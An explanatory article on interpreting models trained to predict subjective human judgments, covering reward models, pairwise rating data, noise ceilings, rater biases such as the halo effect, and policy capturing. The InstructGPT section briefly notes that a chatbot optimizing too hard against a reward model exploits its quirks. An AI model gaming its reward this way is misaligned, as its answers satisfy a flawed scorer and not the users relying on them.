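# Interpreting models trained to predict subjective human judgments

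## Models that predict a judgment, and what it means to explain one

A judgment-predicting model is a machine-learning model trained to predict human ratings or choices that have no independent correct answer. Such models estimate how good a synthetic voice will sound to listeners, how safe a street will look to a pedestrian, or how funny people will find a joke. Reward models are also judgment-predicting models. They score chatbot answers, and AI companies use the scores to train chatbots. First-impression predictors, another type, estimate how people will judge a stranger's traits from a face or a short video.

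Interpretability research, the study of why a trained network produces its outputs, is simplest when someone can check those outputs. If a network misclassifies a husky as a wolf, an explanation based on the snow behind the dog exposes an error. When a model predicts human judgments, it is less clear what an explanation describes. A finding that longer answers get higher scores might describe the raters, the network trained on their ratings, or the answers.

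### Reward models

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one chosen. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts these labels with the ones in a mathematical dataset, because annotators are influenced by instructions, time pressure and cultural habit, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

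To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". And because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, training never settles how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another. An explanation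 of a single reward score is therefore, underneath, an explanation of why one answer outscores another answer to the same prompt.

The network is usually a language model with a new last layer. Developers take a base model, meaning the pretrained network they build on, and attach a small layer that converts its internal numbers at the end of the answer into one score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which released a large open collection of human preference data, built reward models this way from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. (It also tried a newer type, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer first and then derives a score from the critique.) For each pair, training computes the loss

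−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the network to lower it. If the chosen answer leads by two points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by two the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the network gets badly wrong push hardest. Nothing in this loss mentions helpfulness, accuracy or length. Any detectable difference between chosen and rejected answers can help to lower it.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how the score then steers a chatbot. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs each time, and the training set covered some 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from the pairs. The chatbot then wrote answers to other prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the chatbot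 toward whatever had scored well. Leaving out a further term that preserved older skills, the algorithm maximized

r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the chatbot in training and the starting chatbot assign to the answer. The second term penalizes drift from the starting point, with β setting its strength, because a chatbot that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's quirks. Lambert describes this method as now just one component of a chatbot's later training, next to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It handles mostly style and preferences that are hard to quantify, which is to say the part where no checker exists.

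### First-impression predictors

ChaLearn, an organizer of machine-learning competitions, published the First Impressions dataset in 2016. Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, cut 10,000 15-second clips from 3,060 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared the clips in pairs. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were screening job candidates for a growing company. For each pair, the workers picked the person who seemed more friendly (standing for extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organized (conscientiousness), comfortable (low neuroticism) and imaginative (openness), and then the one they would rather interview. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining First Impressions* that about 2,500 workers judged 321,684 pairs.

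The organizers had workers compare pairs of clips instead of using the simpler method of rating each clip from 1 to 5, because each worker labeled only a small batch and one worker's 3 may be another's 4. *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*, a companion paper, explains that a comparison cancels a worker's general harshness, since it affects both clips equally. A comparison does not cancel a prejudice about age or race, which can favor one of the two clips. Comparing every clip with every other would have taken nearly 50 million judgments. Simulations indicated that far fewer would be enough, and the organizers bought about 0.6% of that number, or some 64 comparisons per clip.

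A Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which uses the same formula, then gave each clip a score on each trait, choosing the scores that made the workers' actual choices most probable. Contestants trained neural networks to predict these scores from image and sound, so the formula was applied before any network was trained. In a reward model, the formula is applied to the network's own scores. The winning entry in 2016 accounted for 45% of the variance in the trait scores on average, with 54% for conscientiousness and 34% for agreeableness.

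No two workers saw the same pair, so the original data cannot show how much they agreed. Escalante and colleagues therefore showed 100 of the pairs to 12 new participants and computed the entropy of their choices, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when disagreement is greatest. Entropy averaged 0.72 for "organized" and 0.85 for "imaginative". In a two-way choice, those values correspond to splits of about 80–20 and 72–28.

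### What "no ground truth" means

Ponce-López and colleagues considered interviewing people themselves and giving them personality tests. They decided against it, partly because they judged the results of such tests to be biased and variable. They acknowledged that predicting viewers' perceptions is a different task from assessing real personality.

That decision shows that a score might aim at any of three things. The first is one rater's response, such as whether this worker picked the clip on the left. The second is the average response of a population, such as the share of all such workers who would pick that clip. The third is the quality the question named, such as whether the speaker is in fact organized. Anyone can look up the worker's click and estimate the population's share by recruiting more people, but the dataset has no measurement of how organized the speaker is. For the funniness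 of a joke, it is doubtful that a measurement independent of people's responses could even exist. "No ground truth" therefore means that nobody can use the ratings to find out whether the people were right. A model that predicts judgments can still be wrong about how people will respond.

A model that looks for tumors in scans may also learn from human labels, in this case those of radiologists. But as Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) observe in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, the tumor is either there or not, and biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up eventually confirms which. When the model and the radiologists disagree, a doctor can find out who was wrong, and can check whether the region that an explanation highlights held malignant tissue. Resnick and colleagues place jokes at the opposite end of the spectrum and content moderation somewhere between. One platform may hold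 that its policy fixes a right answer for every post, while another may hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so, and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

Some of what people judge in a chatbot answer can be checked against facts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One is long, uses bold type throughout, and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. An open reward model named FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the false answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred. That is nearly a tie, but the ranking is still wrong as a matter of botany. Much else that raters weigh, such as tone, thoroughness or tact, can't be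 checked this way.

An average response depends on whose responses are averaged. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment of the same kind, warned against judging a chatbot by the same pool of labelers who had trained it, because a good result would show that the system fits their ratings, but not whether those ratings capture what anyone cares about. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

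### The noise ceiling

Even a model that perfectly predicts people's average response will not exactly match a real dataset, because raters disagree and each item has ratings from only a few of them. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the ratings that a model could reach, given how much raters agree.

The derivation is short. Let Y be an item's mean rating in the dataset, and let T be the mean that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. Y equals T plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in Y that comes from T, or Var(T) / Var(Y). A perfect predictor outputs T. The noise is unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T), and

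corr(T, Y) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) · Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √reliability.

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.64. The ceiling on a model's correlation with them is √0.64 = 0.80, so a model whose predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.60 has reached 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% of the ceiling. The same model explains only 0.36 / 0.64 = 56% of the explainable variance.

To estimate reliability, researchers commonly split the raters into two random halves, correlate the halves' mean ratings, and correct for the halving with the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of recruiting more raters. If one rating has reliability ρ, the mean of n ratings has reliability nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic representations, calculated its ceilings both from split halves and from the correlation between single raters, and the results differed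 by less than 0.005. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), images had an average of 7.4 ratings each, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, and the ceiling was about 0.73. By the formula, 20 ratings per image would raise the ceiling to 0.87.

Comparing a model's correlation with the ceiling set by noise in the ratings helps to distinguish a weak model from noisy data. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) examined DNSMOS Pro, which predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Over a whole test set, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation dropped to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701, so noisy ratings account for some of the drop and the model's shortcomings for much of the rest.

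For preference pairs, the rate at which labelers agree similarly limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently, a model that always picked the response most labelers preferred would match a single labeler in at most (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2 of cases, or about 84%.

These calculations can't detect an error that the raters share. If every rater treats a deep voice as a sign of competence, the error appears in both halves of the panel, and the reliability estimate includes it as signal. A model at its ceiling has learned to predict the average response, including the raters' shared mistakes.

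### The forms an explanation takes

Most explanations of these models name features and state how they relate to the score. Features are describable properties of the rated item, such as length, list formatting or a smile.

A heatmap marks the regions of an image that most affect a model's output. One way to make it is to mask one patch at a time and record how much the score changes. Models that predict well can still produce different heatmaps for the same image. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The heatmaps generally agreed only weakly across architectures, even between networks that predicted about equally well.

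Linear regression predicts a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. For the ChaLearn data, Escalante and colleagues report a regression that predicts interview scores from the five trait scores with an R² of 0.91. Conscientiousness has the largest weight and extraversion the smallest. The regression relates one set of human labels to another and does not involve a neural network.

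Other researchers look for named features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's internal numbers into a few active features that people can often name. *SteerRM* (2026) used such features to find and suppress the parts of a reward model that respond to formatting.

A counterfactual rewrite is a version of an item edited to change one feature and, as far as possible, nothing else. The explanation is the difference between the model's scores for the original and the rewrite. Any of these explanations can also be written as a sentence in plain words, as ChaLearn asked for in a 2017 contest.

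### Raters, model or thing judged

Suppose an analyst fits a regression to a reward model's scores and finds a positive weight on length, with scores 0.3 higher for every extra hundred words. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer should win 57% of comparisons against an otherwise equal answer that is a hundred words shorter. This weight can be interpreted in three ways, and its value is the same under each.

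The network learned its scores from raters' choices, so its weight on length may mean that raters pick longer answers when other things are equal, whether or not they would say so. If they do, new raters who compare an answer with a padded copy of it should tend to choose the padded copy.

Or it may reveal something about the model. Perhaps the raters chose answers with more detail, and the detailed answers in the training pairs happened to be long. Length is easier to detect than useful detail and would have lowered the training loss nearly as much, so the model may have learned to score length instead. In that case, padding an answer raises its score but doesn't make people like it more, and may annoy them.

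The remaining possibility is that the weight reflects something about the answers themselves. Raters may be right to choose longer answers, because a longer answer more often covers what the asker needed. The weight would then measure, through the raters' choices, how an answer's length relates to its usefulness. Testing this requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether people who got longer answers went on to solve their problems.

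## Known errors of human raters, and which of them a model learns

Psychologists had studied human raters' errors for about a century before anyone trained a reward model. Most of that research concerns people rating other people, such as officers judging cadets or examiners marking essays. It is relevant to models that predict human judgments because some errors affect what a model learns more than others. If every rater shares an illusion, the network learns to predict it, whereas a strict rater may do no harm at all.

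### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of distinct traits rose and fell together. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of the figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 cadets, different qualities correlated at 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64. Across eight judges, ratings of flying ability and another quality had an average correlation of 0.67.

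Such high correlations are suspicious because random rating errors should lower them. If ratings of two qualities each had a reliability of 0.64, the ratings would correlate at only 0.64 even if the qualities themselves were perfectly correlated. At that reliability, a judge whose ratings correlated at 0.64 would have to believe that the two qualities always went together.

A high correlation still doesn't prove a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that pleasant people may really be better looking on average. To rule that out, they kept the person the same and changed only how likable he was.

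In one experiment, 118 University of Michigan students watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a marked accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and welcomed discussion. The other half saw a version in which he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm-version group liked his accent, but a large majority of the cold-version group disliked it.

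The instructor may have smiled more in the warm version. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. What he said must therefore have changed how the original viewers judged his appearance and mannerisms. The silent tapes can't show whether the same is true of his accent, which he might have softened in the warm version.

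The students did not know that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said that it had not. One insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Nisbett and Wilson asked another group the reverse question, whether their other ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version got the direction of influence backwards, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters for their reasons would not have uncovered the effect.

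First-impression ratings could easily contain a halo effect. In the ChaLearn data, for instance, the trait scores predict the interview score very closely. Workers who formed one general impression of each speaker would produce that pattern, but so would workers who judged the traits separately and then used them to decide whom to interview. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* presents a statistical method for separating raters whose marks are similar because the criteria overlap from those whose marks are similar because of bias. In simulations, the method identified the biased raters accurately when each had rated enough people. But because it classifies some raters as normal and others as biased, it is unlikely to help where all raters have the same halo.

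### Severity, leniency and central tendency

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale.

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined rating errors inconsistently. Some defined severity as scoring people lower than they deserved, which requires a true score that nobody has. Others measured it from the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average worker deserves a middle score. Where no independent right answer exists, raters can only be compared with each other, so a panel that is too harsh as a whole will look normal. The paper also distinguishes central tendency, which is clustering ratings around the midpoint, from restriction of range, which is clustering them anywhere on the scale.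 A rater who gives everyone 4 out of 5 shows restriction of range but not central tendency, and the ratings are as uninformative as if everyone had received a 3.

To estimate severity apart from quality, researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. Its name refers to the several facets of a rating, such as the essay, the criterion and the rater. In the notation of the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, the model is

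ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − β − α − τ(k).

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the proficiency of the person rated, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the rater, and τ(k) is the difficulty of the step up to score k. These last four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by e (about 2.7). If an average rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, a rater who is one logit stricter and is choosing between the same two scores will choose the 4 in 27% of cases.

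Eckes applied the model to 307 essays by learners of German, which 18 trained specialists had scored on a four-level scale. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread among the writers. An essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighboring scores were about a hundred times greater with the most lenient rater than with the strictest. One pair of raters had 21 essays in common. They agreed exactly on five, and the same rater gave the higher score on all the other 16. Yet their scores correlated at 0.66, because they broadly agreed on which essays were better.

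The model can tell a strict rater from a weak batch of essays only if the raters' work overlaps. Two raters scored each German essay, and one rater also scored two essays from every other rater's pile, which linked all 18 raters. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, it can calculate a "fair score", the score that a rater of average severity would have given.

Raters of chatbots differ in severity too. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, compared five raters on 100 conversations from DICES, a public dataset in which people judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Severity ranged over 2.49 logits, a twelvefold difference in odds. A high rating meant that the rater saw harm, so the most "severe" rater was the one who hardly ever saw any. The estimate is rough because the statistical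 model assumes that all the questions measure one underlying quality, and the six safety questions did not. Some of the spread may also be honest disagreement about what counts as harmful.

### Which errors survive training

Some bookkeeping shows where each error goes. Write rater j's score for item i as

y(i, j) = q(i) + c(i) − a(j) + e(i, j).

Here q is the quality that the question asks about, c is the average error that raters make about that item, and a is the rater's severity. Everything else goes into e, including slips and personal taste. For a subjective quality nobody can measure q and c separately, but the letters help to keep track of them. If one rater compares answers A and B, the difference between the scores is

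y(A, j) − y(B, j) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [c(A) − c(B)] + [e(A, j) − e(B, j)].

When rater j compares two items, the rater's constant severity a(j) cancels out, which is why ChaLearn's organizers chose comparisons. Preference pairs keep constant severity out of a reward model's training data in the same way.

Absolute scores lose this protection when raters see different items. Imagine two raters, one of them a point stricter, who divide a batch of equally good answers between them. The batch has as many short answers as long ones. By an accident of scheduling, the strict rater scores 80% of the short answers and 20% of the long ones. Strictness then lowers the average score by 0.8 points for short answers and by 0.2 points for long ones, which gives long answers a false advantage of

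0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.

A network trained on these scores would learn to reward length. An analyst would find a positive weight on length, although neither rater prefers long answers. The weight would result from the work schedule. More data collected on the same schedule would make the 0.6 more precise but would not remove the error.

Random assignment solves the problem, since each rater then scores about half of the long answers and half of the short ones. Subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores can remove real differences between answers along with differences in strictness. If the long answers in this example were truly one point better, the strict rater's average would be low partly because that rater scored more short answers, and the subtraction would shrink the gap between long and short answers to 0.64 points. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this by relying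 on items that several raters have scored.

Central tendency distorts scores more than comparisons. A rater who halves every distance from the midpoint of a five-point scale turns a deserved 5 into a 4 and a deserved 2 into a 2.5. The order stays the same, so the rater would still choose the better answer from a pair. A network trained on the scores would learn the right ranking, but with gaps between answers that are too small.

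Random slips have a similar effect on preference pairs. An answer with a true lead of two points should win 88% of comparisons. If raters click the wrong button one time in ten, it wins 80%, and the Bradley–Terry model still ranks it ahead but estimates its lead at about 1.4 points.

Comparing answers also introduces its own error, because raters may favor one side of the screen. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position. Shuffling the order of answers turns this bias into something close to random noise. But if the newer chatbot's answer always appears on the right, a bias toward the right will look like a preference for the newer chatbot.

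Shared errors are harder to remove. Suppose a polished style makes raters overrate an answer's accuracy by half a point on average, while the random part of a single rating has a standard deviation of one point. Averaging four ratings cuts the random part to 0.5, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.1, but neither reduces the half-point halo error. Saal and colleagues cite a researcher who recommended averaging several judges as a remedy for halo in 1922. This works to the extent that the judges have different general impressions. When the same thing impresses them all, the error is part of c, which remains after averaging and after the subtraction in a paired comparison, so the network's training target is q + c.

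A rater's severity cancels out only if it is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions that assumption, because raters may treat some subjects more harshly than others and may change during a session. A rater who grows stricter over an afternoon still compares two answers fairly if they are shown together, but scores given hours apart will differ. A rater who is strict only with long answers in effect prefers short ones, and comparing answers does not remove that preference.

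Working conditions might also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that psychological strain among annotation workers could cause such a shift, and that adding workers under the same strain would not average it out. The argument about averaging is sound, but the paper does not test whether strain has this effect, leaving that to future experiments.

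### What annotators miss in chatbot answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early experiment that looked for a shared error of this kind in ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers had language models respond to the same kinds of prompts under different hidden instructions. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone, another for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the outputs, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the outputs actually contained, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

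The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without a tone instruction, partly because cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers nevertheless marked more errors in the cautious outputs.

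Training a reward model on such judgments would push it to score a confident tone highly, since raters let more errors pass when the tone is confident. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show which influences the other, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Their estimate of the true error rate is also limited because it rests on their own judgment. The comparison between tones is more persuasive evidence, though the models used are now several generations old.

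In the same work, Hosking and colleagues also found what looks like a halo effect. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. An irrelevant response can still be accurate, and the researchers had told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. But workers marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression spread to the separate error judgments, much as dislike of the Belgian instructor spread to his appearance.

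Later work suggests that people still have trouble recognizing wrong answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested labels on chatbot answers meant to help users judge how reliable the answers were. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they gave correct ones an average accuracy rating of 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a standardized difference of 0.161. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore an incorrect one only about 55% of the time. Answers with a confidence label or a source label got the highest ratings, by small margins, and the labels' effects largely disappeared once participants knew which answers were correct. The participants judged answers as users would, so the result applies to paid annotators only if they check facts no more carefully than users do.

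Attitudes toward AI can act like severity. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed suggestions from an AI system and showed a weak tendency to leave its errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those with more negative views of AI made more corrections, including to suggestions that were already right. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey on attitudes, so this pattern reflects a self-selected minority. By the derivation above, a general distrust of AI would cancel when both answers in a pair come from chatbots, but would count against the chatbot if a person wrote the other answer.

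Random inconsistency among annotators only narrows the gaps between scores, but inconsistency can also skew scores in particular directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found such a skew in two datasets of human feedback, reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some annotators have no settled opinion and make one up from cues in the task. If many of them use the same cue, their answers add to the error that annotators share. These changes don't prove that the filtered labels are better, because the people removed may also have held different views.

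Giving less weight to unreliable annotators can reduce the influence of careless raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, the scores averaged 0.646, with a tail of annotators below 0.4. In HelpSteer2, which had a small group of annotators, they ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Without known correct answers, such scores have to be based on consistency, so raters who all trust a confident tone can still score as reliable.

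Even a large number of wrong labels can be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* adapted a choice blindness test from psychology, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and then asks about it. Annotators who had picked one chatbot answer generally failed to notice when the researchers presented the other as their choice. Reward models trained on swapped labels learned the errors, but standard performance measures did not visibly change.

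## The view that an explanation describes the raters

Perhaps the most natural view is that explaining a judgment-predicting model explains the people who supplied its labels. The training loss gives a reason to believe this. Suppose that a share p of raters would choose answer A over answer B, and that the network gives A a probability of q. The average loss over many raters is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

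which is smallest when q = p. The network therefore does best when it predicts exactly the share of raters who would choose A, so a pattern in its scores should reflect a pattern in their choices.

Decades before reward models existed, psychologists drew the same kind of inference from regressions fitted to clinicians' judgments.

### Policy capturing

Policy capturing means fitting a regression to an expert's judgments to recover the weight that the expert gives to each piece of information. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, worked out how to do this for clinical psychologists. The judge sees every case as the same short list of numbers, such as test scores, and sees nothing else. Any consistent pattern in the judgments must then come from those numbers. The analyst fits a weighted sum,

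J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ,

where J is the judgment and each X is one piece of information, and picks the weights A that make the sum correlate most closely with the judgments.

Two people, whom Hoffman calls Judge 15 and Judge 18, estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then repeated the task several days later. The weighted sum correlated with Judge 15's estimates at 0.948 and with Judge 18's at 0.829. Correcting for each judge's inconsistency, as with a noise ceiling, raises the correlations to about 1.00 and 0.907. The weighted sum therefore explained essentially all of the consistent variance in Judge 15's estimates, but left about 18% of the consistent variance in Judge 18's unexplained.

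Hoffman did not conclude that Judge 15 was adding up weighted scores, because a formula can reproduce a judge's ratings without reproducing the process behind them. Suppose that a judge's ratings fit the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY). They fit X + Y equally well, since the two expressions are equal whenever the sum is positive, so no one could tell from any set of ratings which calculation the judge performs. Hoffman called such a formula a "paramorphic representation" of the judge, borrowing the term from mineralogy. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because both are calcium carbonate but their crystals differ in structure.

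This limits the claim about raters to what evidence can support. A regression on a reward model's scores may show that raters' choices vary with length, but it can't show that any rater thought about length.

A weight can mislead even as a description of choices. Hoffman borrowed an example from a statistics textbook in which one cue correlates with the judgments at 0.40. A second cue doesn't correlate with the judgments at all, but it correlates with the first cue at 0.707. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second a weight of −0.57, because subtracting the second cue removes variation in the first that is unrelated to the judgments. The −0.57 would appear even if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments, then dividing by the squared correlation between the weighted sum of the cues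 and the judgments. The resulting relative weights are 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second.

The remedy depends on the analysis including the cues the judge used. For example, a judge might estimate students' intelligence from their school records and ignore their fathers' IQs. A regression with both cues will give the father's IQ no relative weight. If the analyst leaves out the school record, the father's IQ will pick up some of the school record's weight, because the two are correlated. Hoffman could avoid this by controlling what his judges saw. Nobody can list everything that a rater sees in a face or a 500-word answer, so an explanation of a model that predicts judgments may attribute the influence of an unlisted feature to a listed one.

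### How a model can outdo its judge

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) compared clinicians with mathematical models of their own judgments. On the diagnostic task he studied, the models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. This held even when he built the models from a small set of cases and tested both models and clinicians on new ones.

An imitation can beat the original because it is more consistent. Write each judgment as J = M + E, where M is the fitted weighted sum and E is whatever remains, including tiredness and slips. If E has no relation to the true answer C, then

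corr(M, C) = corr(J, C) / R,

where R is the correlation between the weighted sum and the judgments. A clinician whose diagnoses correlate with the truth at 0.40, and whose judgments fit a weighted sum at R = 0.80, has a model that correlates with the truth at 0.50.

The remainder may also contain insight that a weighted sum can't express, in which case dropping it reduces accuracy. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* weighs this loss against the gain from removing noise and concludes that replacing a judge with a model of that judge ("bootstrapping") slightly improves accuracy under almost any realistic conditions. It recommends bootstrapping especially where information about the right answer is missing or vague, as it usually is with ratings of chatbots and faces. On this account, a judgment-predicting model contains the raters' policy with much of the noise removed,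 and would be better to study than any one rater's choices.

However, the fact that a model predicts better than the judge is weak evidence that it has found the judge's weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed situations in which linear models with random weights of the right sign predicted better than both human judges and models fitted to those judges.

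An equation can predict judgments well even when its weights are wrong. Suppose a judge relies on two cues that correlate at 0.5, and gives one four times the weight of the other. An equation that weights them equally will still correlate with the judge's policy at 0.94. Features of chatbot answers are also correlated. Detailed answers are often long and often contain lists, so several quite different sets of weights could predict raters' choices about equally well.

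Fitted weights can still reveal a bias. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) fitted one linear model to psychologists' judgments of psychiatric patients and another to the patients' actual diagnoses. Comparing the two showed that the psychologists gave signs of pathology too much weight relative to other information. Without a record of the right answers to compare against, a model of the judgments can show how judges use a cue, but not whether they overuse it.

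### What judges report about their own policies

A researcher could also ask raters what they look for, but people often don't know. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, students didn't realize that liking an instructor had changed how they saw his appearance.

Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to their importance, then compared the points with the relative weights from the regression. Judge 18's points closely matched the weights. Judge 15's differed, most clearly on three of the nine pieces of information, although a weighted sum had reproduced Judge 15's estimates almost perfectly. Judge 15 apparently followed a simple policy but had trouble describing it.

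A counseling psychologist whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D gave a much more elaborate account. D rated people's sociability from eight personality scales, and reported looking for an overall pattern in which some scales mattered only in pairs and scores near the average hardly counted. Hoffman reports that a model built to this description, which multiplied paired scales together and gave extra weight to extreme scores, correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated at 0.91. D had also overstated the importance of the pairs. Hoffman suggested that "one likes to think of himself as being more complex than he actually is", but acknowledged that the evidence came from only one person.

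These cases support explaining a model of the raters rather than relying on the raters' own accounts. They don't show that introspection is worthless, since Judge 18 did well at it. A regression can also only reveal a policy in terms of the variables included in it.

### First impressions of people who don't exist

The case for this view is especially strong for faces. In the review *Face evaluation*, researchers who began modeling face judgments more than 15 years earlier write that they originally aimed to find the features that drive a judgment or to read the mental representations behind it. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) pursued that aim on a large scale.

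They generated 1,004 realistic faces with StyleGAN2, a neural network that makes images of people who don't exist. They recruited 4,157 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the faces with a slider on 34 attributes, from age and hair color to trustworthiness and smartness. In each session, a participant judged 100 faces on one attribute, then saw 20 of them again to check consistency. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, for a total of 1,020,000 judgments. The researchers did not define the attributes because they wanted people's intuitive understanding of each.

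StyleGAN2 represents every face as a list of 512 numbers. For each attribute, Peterson and colleagues fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the average rating, which makes the method a form of policy capturing with 512 cues. On faces left out of the fitting, most of the models explained between 50% and 80% of the variance in average ratings. Models of how familiar or typical a face looked explained less, but the familiarity model was still close to its noise ceiling because people agree little about who looks familiar.

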